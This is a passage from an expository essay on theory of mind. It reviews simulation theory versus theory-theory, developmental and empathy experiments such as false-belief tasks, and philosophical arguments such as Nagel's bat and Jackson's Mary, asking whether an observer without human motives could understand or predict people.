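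If Heal is right, an observer must be able to reason about the things the woman reasons about, but it does not follow that the observer must feel what she feels, just as a pocket calculator can produce the bookkeeper's total without feeling anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heal later limited simulation to steps that make rational sense. If you want sushi and believe you can order it from a certain restaurant by phone, I can work out what you will do by imagining the same desire and belief. If you have taken a drug, I need to know what the drug does, which I can't learn by imagining. Taking it myself would be an experiment rather than a simulation.

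The effect of several hours without nicotine on the woman's mood seems to be the same kind of case as the drug. On Heal's account, understanding it takes information, although this is where a former smoker would appear to have the greatest advantage over an observer who has never craved anything. Once she has the craving, the woman may tell herself that one more packet will make no difference because she is going to stop on Monday, and anyone who can reason about packets and days of the week can follow that. The boundary between what takes information and what takes only shared reasoning may be less clear in practice. The friend sees at once that the former husband matters because the friend knows what embarrassment is like, and what people find relevant probably depends on what they care about as well as on how they reason.

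### Errors that a simulation should not make

Stich and Nichols argued in 1992 that if people predict others by simulation, running their own decision-making system, they should correctly predict even behaviour that they have never heard of and cannot explain. Similarly, a good enough model plane in a wind tunnel will reproduce a quirk of the real plane that no textbook mentions. If people use a theory instead, their predictions should be wrong wherever the theory has a gap.

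Their best-known test case comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. She sold one-dollar tickets in an office football pool, letting some people choose their ticket and handing one to the others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the people who had chosen asked for more than four times as much as the others. Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, who did not expect such a difference. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the test was unfair. Langer's buyers had each been in only one of the two situations and had kept their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both situations within a couple of minutes and so may have imagined the wrong things.

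Nichols, Stich and colleagues therefore ran a better experiment, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They gave 30 people a ticket each for a $30 lottery and let half of them choose their ticket. After a five-minute grammar task, they asked each person how much they would sell the ticket back for. Two other groups each watched a video of one person going through this procedure, either with or without a choice of ticket, and predicted that person's price.

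| Average price | Ticket handed over | Ticket chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| Participants in the new experiment | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predictions by people watching the video | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| The same, without predictions above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the two groups of viewers was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues hold that a simulation can go wrong only if the predictor's decision-making system differs from the other person's or the predictor imagines the wrong beliefs and desires. They thought both were unlikely here, because the viewers came from the same population as the sellers and had watched the whole procedure.

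Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, then tried four times to reproduce the original difference under the conditions that Nichols and colleagues had used, and failed each time. They concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors and is a poor test of simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that their own sellers had shown the difference, and that whatever caused it must have been visible to viewers of the video. But with 15 people in each group and prices that varied a lot from person to person, the difference could have been due to chance. In that case there was nothing on the video to notice, and a perfect simulation would have predicted no difference either.

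Nichols and colleagues had better evidence from a study by Loewenstein and Adler. Students looked at a mug with their university's logo and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it if they owned it. They then received the mug. In one group the average prediction was $3.73 and the average actual price was $5.40. People usually value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, and these students had not foreseen it in themselves. They were predicting their own decisions, so the error can hardly have come from using a decision-making system that differed from the one they were simulating. A simulation theorist has to say that they failed to imagine owning a mug properly, but if people can't imagine that, it is unclear why their predictions are so often right.

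The mug study also suggests that being capable of a feeling is not enough to predict its effects. The students could become attached to a mug, but imagining that they owned it did not produce the attachment, or not enough of it. Someone who had read about the endowment effect could have improved on their predictions without ever having been attached to anything. It is less clear that the result supports theory-theory, because its proponents can explain almost any mistake as a gap in people's theory.

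Simulation theorists have had some success with another of the original cases, in which shoppers choosing between identical garments tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. Few people expect this. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (2006) reports that the preference appears only in a particular spatial arrangement, and that people predict it correctly if they have adequate material to imagine the situation. But unless simulation theorists define adequate material beforehand, they can blame any wrong prediction on a lack of it.

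By then, Stich and Nichols no longer treated such errors as decisive. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they agreed with Heal that what people know can affect a simulation too, so mistakes due to ignorance do not show whether people used simulation or theory. They still thought that simulation theorists needed to explain the mistakes, and in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* they called Heal's restriction to rational processes unprincipled.

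Another of their arguments concerns a mistake young children make. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, a child and another person both saw that a box contained only chocolate nuts, and both heard that one item from the box was now in a bag. Most four-year-olds knew what was in the bag but denied that the other person knew. If they had put themselves in the other person's place, they should have answered correctly. Stich and Nichols conclude that these children had not yet learned that people can come to know things by inference. The result fits theory-theory well, although it concerns knowledge rather than motives.

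### Whether the accounts are really different

Some philosophers suspect that simulation is only another way of using a theory. Dennett raised this worry in 1987 by imagining that he was a suspension bridge. His prediction of what he would do in a high wind would depend on how much physics he knew. He asked why imagining that he was another person should be any different.

Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other in a way they don't resemble bridges, so someone who imagines another person's situation can use their own reactions to predict the other person's. The philosopher Frank Jackson responded that whoever does this must be assuming that people are alike, which is a small theory. The usual reply is that the likeness only has to exist, and nobody has to assume it. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, with no knowledge of chemistry involved. That seems right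 as an account of how a simulation works, but deciding when to trust one does require knowing how alike the two people are.

Heal found a harder version of the problem. Suppose I could disconnect my heart, feed it pretend inputs and use it to predict how fast yours will beat after three flights of stairs. My predictions would depend on features of my heart, such as its size and muscle, just as predictions from a good theory of hearts would depend on the theory's separate statements. By the definition of unconscious knowledge that many philosophers then accepted, I would have a theory of hearts just by having a heart I could use this way. The same reasoning applied to minds would make simulation theorists theory-theorists. Stich and Nichols avoid this by counting something as a theory only if people store it outside the system they use for making their own decisions. Heal doubts that where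 it is stored matters much philosophically, and prefers to ask whether anyone could understand thoughts about something without being able to think about that thing themselves.

Most researchers now accept some mixture of the two accounts. If I know that Jimmy is always happy when he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can conclude that he is happy without simulating anything. But if he found it in the pocket of the friend he suspected of stealing from him, I may need to imagine his situation to realise that he won't be happy. Nichols and Stich have defended a mixed account in which people rely mostly on theory, while Goldman and Heal give simulation the larger role. Studies of brain activity and of patients with brain damage bear on how people recognise emotions in faces, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet establish how much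 people rely on theory and how much on simulation.

The word "simulation" covers too much, which is part of the trouble. When asked what another person would name as the capital of California, people probably just check what they think it is. In *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation*, Stich and Nichols accept that people do this kind of thing, but find it far more doubtful that people run their own decision-making off-line on pretend desires. They argue that "simulation" names no natural category and that it is not useful to ask whether the theory or the simulation account wins.

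### What an observer unlike us would need

Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, emphasises how much effort simulation saves. This is a good reason to expect people to simulate each other, but it does not apply to an observer that cannot use itself as a model of a person, because such an observer would save no effort by avoiding a theory.

Gordon discusses work by Baker and colleagues, who propose that people infer others' goals by calculating backwards from behaviour, using a model of planning. They present this as a theory that people have, but acknowledge that a simulation account would fit their data just as well. Gordon thinks people reuse their own planning instead. A computer with no goals of its own can do the calculation whichever account is right about people, if it has a model of how people plan and information about which kinds of goal to consider.

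Dennett's bridge is also a better comparison for this observer than it was for people. If the observer tried to imagine being the woman, it would be in much the same position as a person imagining being a bridge, and Heal and Goldman agree that a theory has to guide the imagination in such cases. The dispute between simulation theorists and theory-theorists is about how humans understand each other, and evidence that humans do it by simulation would not rule out something else doing it by theory.

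Gordon makes the stronger claim that to see something as having a mind at all is to see it as another "I", in whose place one could imagine oneself. If he is right, an observer that could not see the woman this way would never think of her as having mental states. But it might still explain and predict what she does from a theory of her internal states, without thinking of them as belonging to an "I".

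How such an observer could get its theory depends partly on which theory-theorists are right. If children work the theory out from evidence using a general ability to learn, another good learner might do the same, although many of children's hypotheses may come from their own wants. If the core of the theory is innate, someone would have to build into the observer what evolution has given people. If people learn the theory from their culture, the observer might learn it from the same culture.

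By Heal's argument, the observer would also have to think competently about whatever people think about, from cigarette prices to what a daughter might copy. She presents this as a claim about how ordinary people understand each other's thoughts, and treats whether anyone could understand them in some other way as a separate question.

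## How theory of mind is studied in humans

Most experiments on theory of mind test whether a particular child, adult or animal attributes mental states to others at all, not whether people do so by using a theory or a simulation. They are still useful for thinking about an observer without human motives, because one can ask what such an observer would need to pass each test.

### A chimpanzee and her critics

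The research began with a chimpanzee called Sarah. Premack and Woodruff showed her short videos of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that he could not reach. They paused each video near the end, gave her two photographs and left the room while she chose one. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box, and she picked it in 21 of 24 trials. Other videos did not involve food. In one, a man shivered beside a heater that had gone out, and Sarah chose a picture of burning paper, which her trainers used to light the heater. When the choice was harder, for example among unlit, burning and burnt-out paper, she made one mistake in 12. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the man was trying to do.

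They also filmed the banana problems with two different men. For Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the solution eight times out of eight. For a man she did not seem to like, she chose it only twice in eight trials and otherwise picked failures and accidents, such as the man falling over the box. Premack and Woodruff noted that she could have been choosing what the man would do, what he should do or what she would like to see him do. The scores alone do not show which.

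Several philosophers, including Dennett, made a more basic objection. The Open University explains that Sarah might have been solving the problem herself and choosing the picture that matched her own solution, without considering the man's goals. Whenever the other person sees the situation correctly, someone who knows only about bananas and boxes will give the same answer as someone who understands minds. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case in which the other person is wrong about something.

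Chimpanzees have not clearly passed tests of that kind. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still calls false-belief understanding in apes doubtful.

### False beliefs

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. Each child heard two stories of this kind. None of the children aged three to four answered correctly both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The younger children usually said that Maxi would look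 where the chocolate really was.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, acted out a shorter version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble. To check that the child has followed the story, the experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start. Every child answered both of these checks correctly. The question about Sally was passed by 23 of 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, and by 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed it, although their group had the highest average mental age. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind.

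That conclusion goes beyond what the test measured. Sally's only motive is to get her marble back, and nobody has to work it out. The children who failed had trouble saying what she would do when her information was out of date. The result doesn't show whether they could have worked out what she wanted.

By 1998 there were so many false-belief experiments, with such varied results, that some researchers doubted whether age made much difference. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies and found that it did. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about four they did better than chance. Wellman and colleagues measured the improvement in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds were 1 at 44 months and rose 2.94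 times with each year of age, so a year later the proportion of right answers was

2.94 / (1 + 2.94) ≈ 75%.

Some changes to the task helped, such as telling the children that someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi. But these changes helped children of all ages by about the same amount, so they do not explain why younger children fail. It made no difference whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person.

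Whether children understand their own beliefs better than other people's matters for the dispute between theory and simulation. In some experiments a child says that a crayon box contains crayons, opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it. Young children tend to say "sweets", and Wellman and colleagues found that they were wrong about their own earlier belief as often as about someone else's. If children first understood beliefs in their own case and then extended this to others, the question about themselves should have been easier. The finding fits the view that children learn a theory of beliefs and apply it to everyone, including themselves, but it is weak evidence about cravings or fears, which may be easier to notice in oneself than a mistaken belief.

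Failing the test does not prove that a child has no concept of false belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child also has to follow two characters, remember where the object was and where it is now, and realise that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

Passing a false-belief test may not prove that a child understands false beliefs either. Medical Xpress (2021) reports experiments in which Maxi's chocolate moves from a blue box to a green one while a red box stands beside them. When asked where Maxi would look, young children chose the blue box half the time and the red box the other half. They may have reasoned that Maxi didn't see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is and will get it wrong. With only two boxes, that reasoning always gives the right answer. The Sally-Anne experiment is some evidence against this explanation. In its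 second round, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which left two places where it wasn't, and most of the typically developing children still chose the one where Sally had put it.

An observer without human motives would have no special difficulty with these tests. It could predict where Sally will look by recording what she saw and assuming that she wants her marble. This is one reason it is hard to interpret the results when language models pass the same tests.

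### Desires before beliefs

Children seem to understand that people want different things before they understand that people can hold false beliefs. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu gave 75 preschool children a series of short tasks and found that most children passed them in the same order. The easiest task, which 95% passed, tested whether they understood that people can have different desires. *The Theory of Mind Scale* (Success for Kids with Hearing Loss, 2014) gives the script. The experimenter introduces a toy figure called Mr Jones and asks whether the child would rather have a carrot or a cookie. Whichever the child chooses, Mr Jones likes the other one, and the child has to say which snack he will pick. The next easiest task tested whether children understood that people can have different beliefs, and the one after that tested whether they understood that someone can be ignorant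 of something. A false-belief task was harder, with 59% passing, and 32% understood that someone can feel one thing and show another.

The first task is about preferences, but the experimenter tells the child what Mr Jones likes, so the child does not have to work it out and only has to avoid giving their own preference. Someone who had never wanted a snack could pass by remembering what the experimenter said.

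The order also varies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differences in belief, perhaps because Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. Deaf children with hearing parents go through the stages in the same order as hearing children but much more slowly, often reaching in adolescence the stages that hearing children reach before school. The encyclopedia attributes the delay to the fact that they don't hear their parents talk about what people think and feel. These children get hungry, angry and lonely like anyone else, so having human motives is evidently not enough to develop a theory of mind on time. The delay is also some evidence that people learn much of the theory from their culture.

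### Broccoli and crackers

In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested whether young children can infer what someone likes from how she behaves. They studied 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child tasted goldfish-shaped crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both. She looked delighted by one, saying "Mmm!", and disgusted by the other, saying "Eww!". For half the children she liked the crackers, as they did, and for the other half she liked the broccoli. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

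The position of the experimenter's hand did not show which food she wanted, so the child had to remember her reactions and realise that someone who enjoyed a food would want more of it. A child who assumed that everybody likes the same things would give her crackers.

| | She likes what the child likes | She likes the other food |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months: gave her some food | 18 | 8 |
| Of these, gave what she liked | 13 (72%) | 1 (13%) |
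| 18 months: gave her some food | 29 | 26 |
| Of these, gave what she liked | 22 (76%) | 18 (69%) |

The 18-month-olds gave the experimenter the food she had seemed to like almost as often when her taste differed from theirs as when it matched. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had seemed to like. Repacholi and Gopnik concluded that by 18 months children infer desires from emotions and know that desires differ between people.

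The evidence about the 14-month-olds is thin because 68% of them gave the experimenter nothing. Those children may have been shy of a stranger or may not have understood the request, and Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some were confused by an adult who seemed to like broccoli. Only eight of the 14-month-olds who saw her enjoy broccoli responded, and the claim that children of that age assume everyone shares their tastes depends on the seven who handed over crackers. The improvement also seems to come late in the period they studied. Among the 18-month-olds who saw her enjoy broccoli, the younger half were right only half the time, while all but one of the older half were right.

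A simpler explanation for the older children's success is that they remembered which food produced the happy face and offered it to see the face again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children could have done the same but did not, and that the children laughed at the disgusted face and seemed more interested in it than in the happy one. The researchers also noticed that some 18-month-olds held out a cracker and then pulled it back, but only when the experimenter liked crackers. Those children seem to have known what she wanted but been unwilling to give it up.

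Later researchers have built on the result. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, accept that children's reasoning about preferences changes between 14 and 18 months and investigate what kind of evidence causes the change. Others have fitted computational models of choice to children's answers. But Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe the evidence on when infants understand preferences and desires as conflicting, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the first signs of this understanding at about one year of age.

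If the 18-month-olds did infer the experimenter's desire, it is not obvious how. They may have known what it is to enjoy a food and imagined enjoying broccoli, or they may have learned the rule that people take more of whatever makes them smile. An observer that had never tasted anything could follow that rule. Her preference was also much easier to infer than most real ones, because she acted it out, it concerned two foods, and she had no conflicting desire. A child who understood her might still not understand a person who enjoys cigarettes and buys them but wants to stop.

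### Looking times and replications

The tests in which children answer questions suggest that they begin to understand false beliefs in the preschool years. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence that infants understand them much earlier, at 15 months. The infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In the key condition, the toy moved to the other box while she could not see it, and she then reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was. Onishi and Baillargeon took this to mean that the infants expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 25-month-olds watching a screen, and 17 of 20 looked first towards the place where an actor with a false belief would be expected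 to search.

If children understood beliefs before they could have learned much from conversation, that would be good evidence that the core of theory of mind is innate.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing these results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) fully reproduced a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to what another person does not know, but not the finding about false beliefs at 18 months. The infants' looking times suggested that they had no clear expectation of what the actor would do. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test, and could not reproduce the results based on where children look in advance or on how they communicate with an adult. In a review of the debate, Schuwerk and Rakoczy conclude that it is unclear when this understanding emerges.

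ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, has since taken up the question. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Baillargeon was one of the researchers, so the study was not the work of sceptics alone. The team began by testing something simpler than false belief, whether people look ahead differently depending on whether a character knows something. Adults did, but the toddlers did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where a character's goal would lead, so the method could detect some expectations at that age. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or failed to show it.

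This makes the case for an innate grasp of belief weaker than it seemed in 2005, but doesn't refute it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over a decade of ManyBabies projects, some infant findings replicated well and others did not. It also reports that the methods have limits that larger samples alone cannot overcome.

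### Guessing what a real person was thinking

In studies that use dolls or actors, the experimenter makes up the thoughts that participants have to infer. Starting in the late 1980s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure what he called empathic accuracy, or how well people infer other people's real thoughts and feelings. In the original version, a hidden camera films two strangers for a few minutes while they sit on a sofa waiting for an experimenter, who has left the room on a pretext. If they agree to let the researchers use the recording, each watches it alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again, but this time the recording stops wherever the other person reported a thought or feeling, and the viewer writes down what they think it was.

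Raters compare each guess with the report and give it two points if the content is essentially the same, one if it is similar and none if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points. Suppose the woman who buys cigarettes reports ten thoughts during a conversation with a stranger. In one of them, she was dreading having to pass the shop on the way home. The stranger might get one point for "she was worried about something" and none for "she was bored". If one of the ten guesses was essentially the same as the report, two were similar and the rest were different, the stranger would score 4 out of 20, or 20%.

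That is about average for strangers. Ickes reports that close friends and married couples score about 35% and that almost nobody scores above 60%. So even people who share human motives and have known each other for years are wrong about most of what the other person is thinking. But the scoring is strict, because a guess has to match a particular thought at a particular moment, and a rough idea is often enough for people to get along.

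Researchers have varied the method to learn where the accuracy comes from. Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast (2007) gave some people the full recording and others only the sound, a transcript or a silent film, and found that the words contributed most. In an earlier experiment, Carol Marangoni and colleagues (1995) showed people recordings of clients talking to a therapist. Participants who were told after each guess what the client had really been thinking became more accurate. Both results are encouraging for an observer that lacks human motives but has plenty of text and someone to correct it. But the participants were all human, and might have used personal experience to interpret the words and the corrections.

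The method relies on people's own reports, which they write after the event. They may forget thoughts, leave out embarrassing ones or misunderstand why they had them. If the woman is deceiving herself about wanting to quit, an observer who sees through this will score lower. Most reports concern passing thoughts, such as wondering what to say next, so an observer could guess every one correctly and still not know whether she prefers smoking to quitting.

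### Reading the mind in the eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test is quicker and far more common. Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2001. It consists of 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words such as "jealous" or "panicked". The participant picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Guessing would give nine right answers on average. In the 2001 study, adults from the general population averaged 26 and a small group of autistic adults averaged 22.

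The photographs came from magazines, and nobody had asked the people in them how they felt. The researchers proposed a word for each picture and kept it if at least five of eight judges chose it. A high score therefore means that someone agrees with other people about which word suits a face. An observer that had learned which words people attach to which eyes would score well even if the judges were wrong about what the people in the photographs felt. Knowing what the words mean also helps a person score well.

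Criticism of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has grown in the 2020s. Wendy Higgins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that had used it and looked for six kinds of evidence that the scores were valid, such as whether people who take it twice get similar results. They found none of the six in 63% of the studies, and the evidence in the rest often fell short of accepted standards. They concluded that findings based on the test are largely uninterpretable. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a person or machine understands what people feel.

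### Brain imaging

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) had people read short stories in a brain scanner to find out which regions are involved in thinking about beliefs. Some stories were about a person with a false belief, and others were about a photograph that was out of date, for example because the apple in it had since fallen from the tree. Both kinds require the reader to keep track of a representation of the world that is no longer true, but only in the first is that representation someone's belief. The temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during the stories about beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* lists it among several regions that such studies have implicated, along with the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, which seems to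 help distinguish oneself from others.

Activity in these regions doesn't show how well someone understands people. Nicholas Dufour and colleagues (2013) found no difference in the pattern of activity between 462 adults without autism and 31 autistic adults given the same kind of stories, although autistic people often have difficulty with social understanding in daily life.

Brain scans have also helped researchers distinguish working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while either they or their partners, seated beside the scanner, received a painful electric shock to the hand. A signal showed each woman who would receive the next shock. Brain regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, including the anterior insula, responded in both cases. Regions that process the location and sensory quality of pain responded only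 to the woman's own. People seem to share some of the unpleasantness of another person's pain, but not the physical sensation. The overlap is not conclusive evidence of this, because the anterior insula is also active in many tasks unrelated to pain.

Sharing another person's feeling and knowing what that person feels can occur separately. A baby who cries on hearing another baby cry may share its distress without attributing distress to it, and a torturer may know what a victim feels without sharing it. In Singer's experiment, the women learned about the pain from a signal, so they did not need to share it to know about it. Her result therefore leaves open whether sharing a feeling helps people recognise it when nobody tells them.

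### Accuracy about preferences

Premack and Woodruff put off the question of whether Sarah's inferences were accurate because they considered it too difficult to study experimentally for the time being. They first wanted to find out whether she attributed mental states to others at all, and much of the later research has kept to that question. A child who passes a false-belief test knows that people can be mistaken, and a toddler who hands over the broccoli seems to know that tastes differ. An observer could know both things and still be wrong about what nearly everyone it met wanted.

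Ickes did measure accuracy about real people, but mostly about their thoughts from moment to moment. To test whether an observer has the woman's preferences right, an experimenter would need to know how she ranks the options from a source other than the observer. For small matters, such as which of two films she would rather see, what she chooses or what she says is usually enough. With the cigarettes, her choice and her statement conflict, so the experimenter would have no agreed answer to check the observer's against.

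## Whether one must have felt a state to recognise it in others

Nearly everyone who took part in those experiments had felt hunger, fear, disappointment and most of the other states that people attribute to each other. Their scores therefore can't show whether an observer needs to have felt a state in order to recognise it. The view that it does has a long history in philosophy, and a defender could set it out as an argument with three premises:

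1. To predict what people will do, an observer must grasp their motives.
2. To grasp a motive, an observer must know what it is like to have it.
3. The only way to know what a motive is like is to have felt it.

It would follow that an observer who had never felt human motives could not predict what people will do.

The first premise is false as it stands, because the shopkeeper predicts the woman's purchases from a tally. A defender could restrict it to situations the tally doesn't cover, such as the death of her father. Or the defender could change the task from prediction to saying what she wants, which nobody could do without grasping her motives.

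The argument then depends on the word "grasp". The second premise is false if grasping a craving means knowing about it, as the pharmacologist who has never smoked does, and true by definition if it means knowing how the craving feels. But in the latter sense, it is unclear why anyone would need to grasp a motive to predict behaviour or even to identify the motive. A defender of the argument has to show that knowing how a motive feels adds something to the pharmacologist's knowledge, and that this addition changes the behaviour predicted or the motive identified.

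### Reliving and explaining

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. He thought that historians understand people of the past by reliving their experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heal and Gordon see early signs of simulation theory in this approach. Dilthey did not require the historian to have had the same experience first, so his approach supports the third premise less than it seems to. He wrote that he, like most people of his time, had little capacity for religious experience, yet could relive Martin Luther's by reading Luther's letters and what contemporaries wrote about him.

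The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood made a stricter claim in *The Idea of History* (1946). To understand why a Roman emperor issued an edict, he argued, a historian has to think through the emperor's situation and the possible ways of dealing with it, and in doing so has the same thought the emperor had. But Collingwood applied this only to thought, and held that nobody can re-enact another person's sensations and feelings. On his account, a historian could re-enact the woman's reasoning about quitting on Monday but not her craving, even if the historian had smoked. Heal later drew a similar line by limiting simulation to steps that make rational sense.

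Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, argued in 1942 that historians can explain an action without reliving it. They need a general claim about how people tend to act in such circumstances, and evidence that the claim is true. Imagining oneself in the other person's place can suggest such a claim, but it isn't evidence for it. A historian could feel completely at one with Caesar and still be wrong about why he crossed the Rubicon. Hempel's example of explanation without empathy was a historian who cannot empathise with a paranoid historical figure but can explain some of that person's actions using the principles of abnormal psychology.

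Hempel seems right that empathy cannot confirm an explanation. His example is less helpful about where explanations come from, because the psychologists who worked out those principles could talk to paranoid patients and had presumably been suspicious of someone themselves. An observer without human motives would need another source of ideas. Hempel also assumed that evidence can decide between explanations, which is reasonable for predictions. But if nothing the woman does later will show whether she really wanted to quit, how the observer came to think so matters more.

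The philosopher William Dray argued in 1957 that people who ask why someone did something usually want to know why it seemed the right thing to do from that person's point of view, rather than what general law explains it. An observer could often answer that question by reasoning from the person's aims and beliefs, without ever having had those aims.

### Bats, Mary and what experience teaches

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the best-known argument that some facts about a mind are accessible only from its own point of view. Bats find their way by sonar. Nagel could imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, but he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He thought that he could not learn this by studying the bat's brain either.

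Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, but he did not claim that this makes bats hard to predict. Biologists who have no idea how sonar feels can tell when a bat is about to catch an insect, because its calls speed up as it closes in. Nagel also thought that one can attribute an experience to someone without being able to imagine it. He wrote that he and a person deaf and blind from birth could not know what each other's experience is like, but that each could still believe the other's experience has a subjective character.

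In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads people to say "the sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later changed his mind.

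It seems that Mary, while still in the room, would not mispredict anyone's choices. A shopper who prefers a red coat to a grey one reaches for it because of events in the eyes, brain and arm, and Mary knows about all of these. Jackson accepted this in 1982. He thought that the felt quality of seeing red has no effect on the physical world. If so, not knowing about it could not lead to a mistake about what anyone does. Most philosophers think that feelings do affect behaviour, but they can say that the effects pass through brain events that Mary knows about. Mary would get a choice wrong only if feelings changed what people do in ways that a complete account of the brain would miss.

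But no real observer has Mary's information. The pharmacologist does not know the state of every cell in the woman's brain, and a former smoker's memory of giving in at six in the evening might fill a gap in the textbooks. Mary's case suggests that prediction does not require felt experience in principle, but it does not show how useful that experience is to someone who knows much less.

David Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains abilities but no new information when she sees red. She can now remember the colour, imagine it and recognise it at a glance. Lewis thought that experience is in practice the best way to acquire these abilities, but that precise enough brain surgery could in principle produce them too. If he was right, the third premise is false. On his account, a person who has never craved anything would lack the abilities to imagine and recognise a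 craving. A friend would use these abilities to simulate the woman, so an observer without them has one less method of answering questions about her. Whether this matters depends on whether another method gives the same answers.

Some philosophers doubt that knowing what an experience is like consists only of abilities. Michael Tye points out that someone looking at a specific shade of red knows what it is like to see it, even if a minute later they couldn't imagine it exactly or tell it from a similar shade. This may be a good objection to Lewis, but it gives no reason to think the extra knowledge would improve anyone's predictions.

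In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed another exception to the third premise. He thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from the shades next to it. Similarly, someone who has never craved nicotine but has been very hungry may have a fair idea of what that craving is like.

Mary's ignorance could matter more for judging what would be good for people. Suppose a second Mary knew every physical fact about nicotine withdrawal but had never felt unwell. She could work out how much money smokers would pay to avoid a week of it, but she might have nothing to compare it with when judging whether it is as bad as they say.

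### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born with a disorder of the small nerve fibres that leaves them unable to feel physical pain. They are a good test of the third premise because they often have to recognise pain in others but have never felt it themselves. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. According to *Misery and Empathy*, a post on the blog Neurocritic (2006), none of the 12 patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers applied pinpricks, strong pressure or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

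In one task, the patients read descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or a dentist drilling a tooth without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. Their ratings of other people's pain did not differ from those of the comparison group. In another task they judged pain from facial expressions, and the two groups' results were again very similar. The third task used video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle, but viewers could not see or hear the injured person's reaction. The patients' ratings for these clips were lower than the comparison group's and varied more from patient to patient, and the patients found the clips less upsetting.

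In the first two tasks, the patients could use what people who feel pain had already told or shown them. They had presumably heard all their lives that drilling a tooth hurts, and had often seen people wince. A clip of a fall with no visible face or audible cry gives no such help. Someone who has landed on their back can remember how much it hurt, while the patients had to estimate the pain from how the accident looked. But they may only have lacked information about which accidents hurt most. A study could test this by telling them after each clip how much the fall had hurt, as Marangoni told participants what therapy clients had been thinking, and checking whether their ratings of new clips improved.

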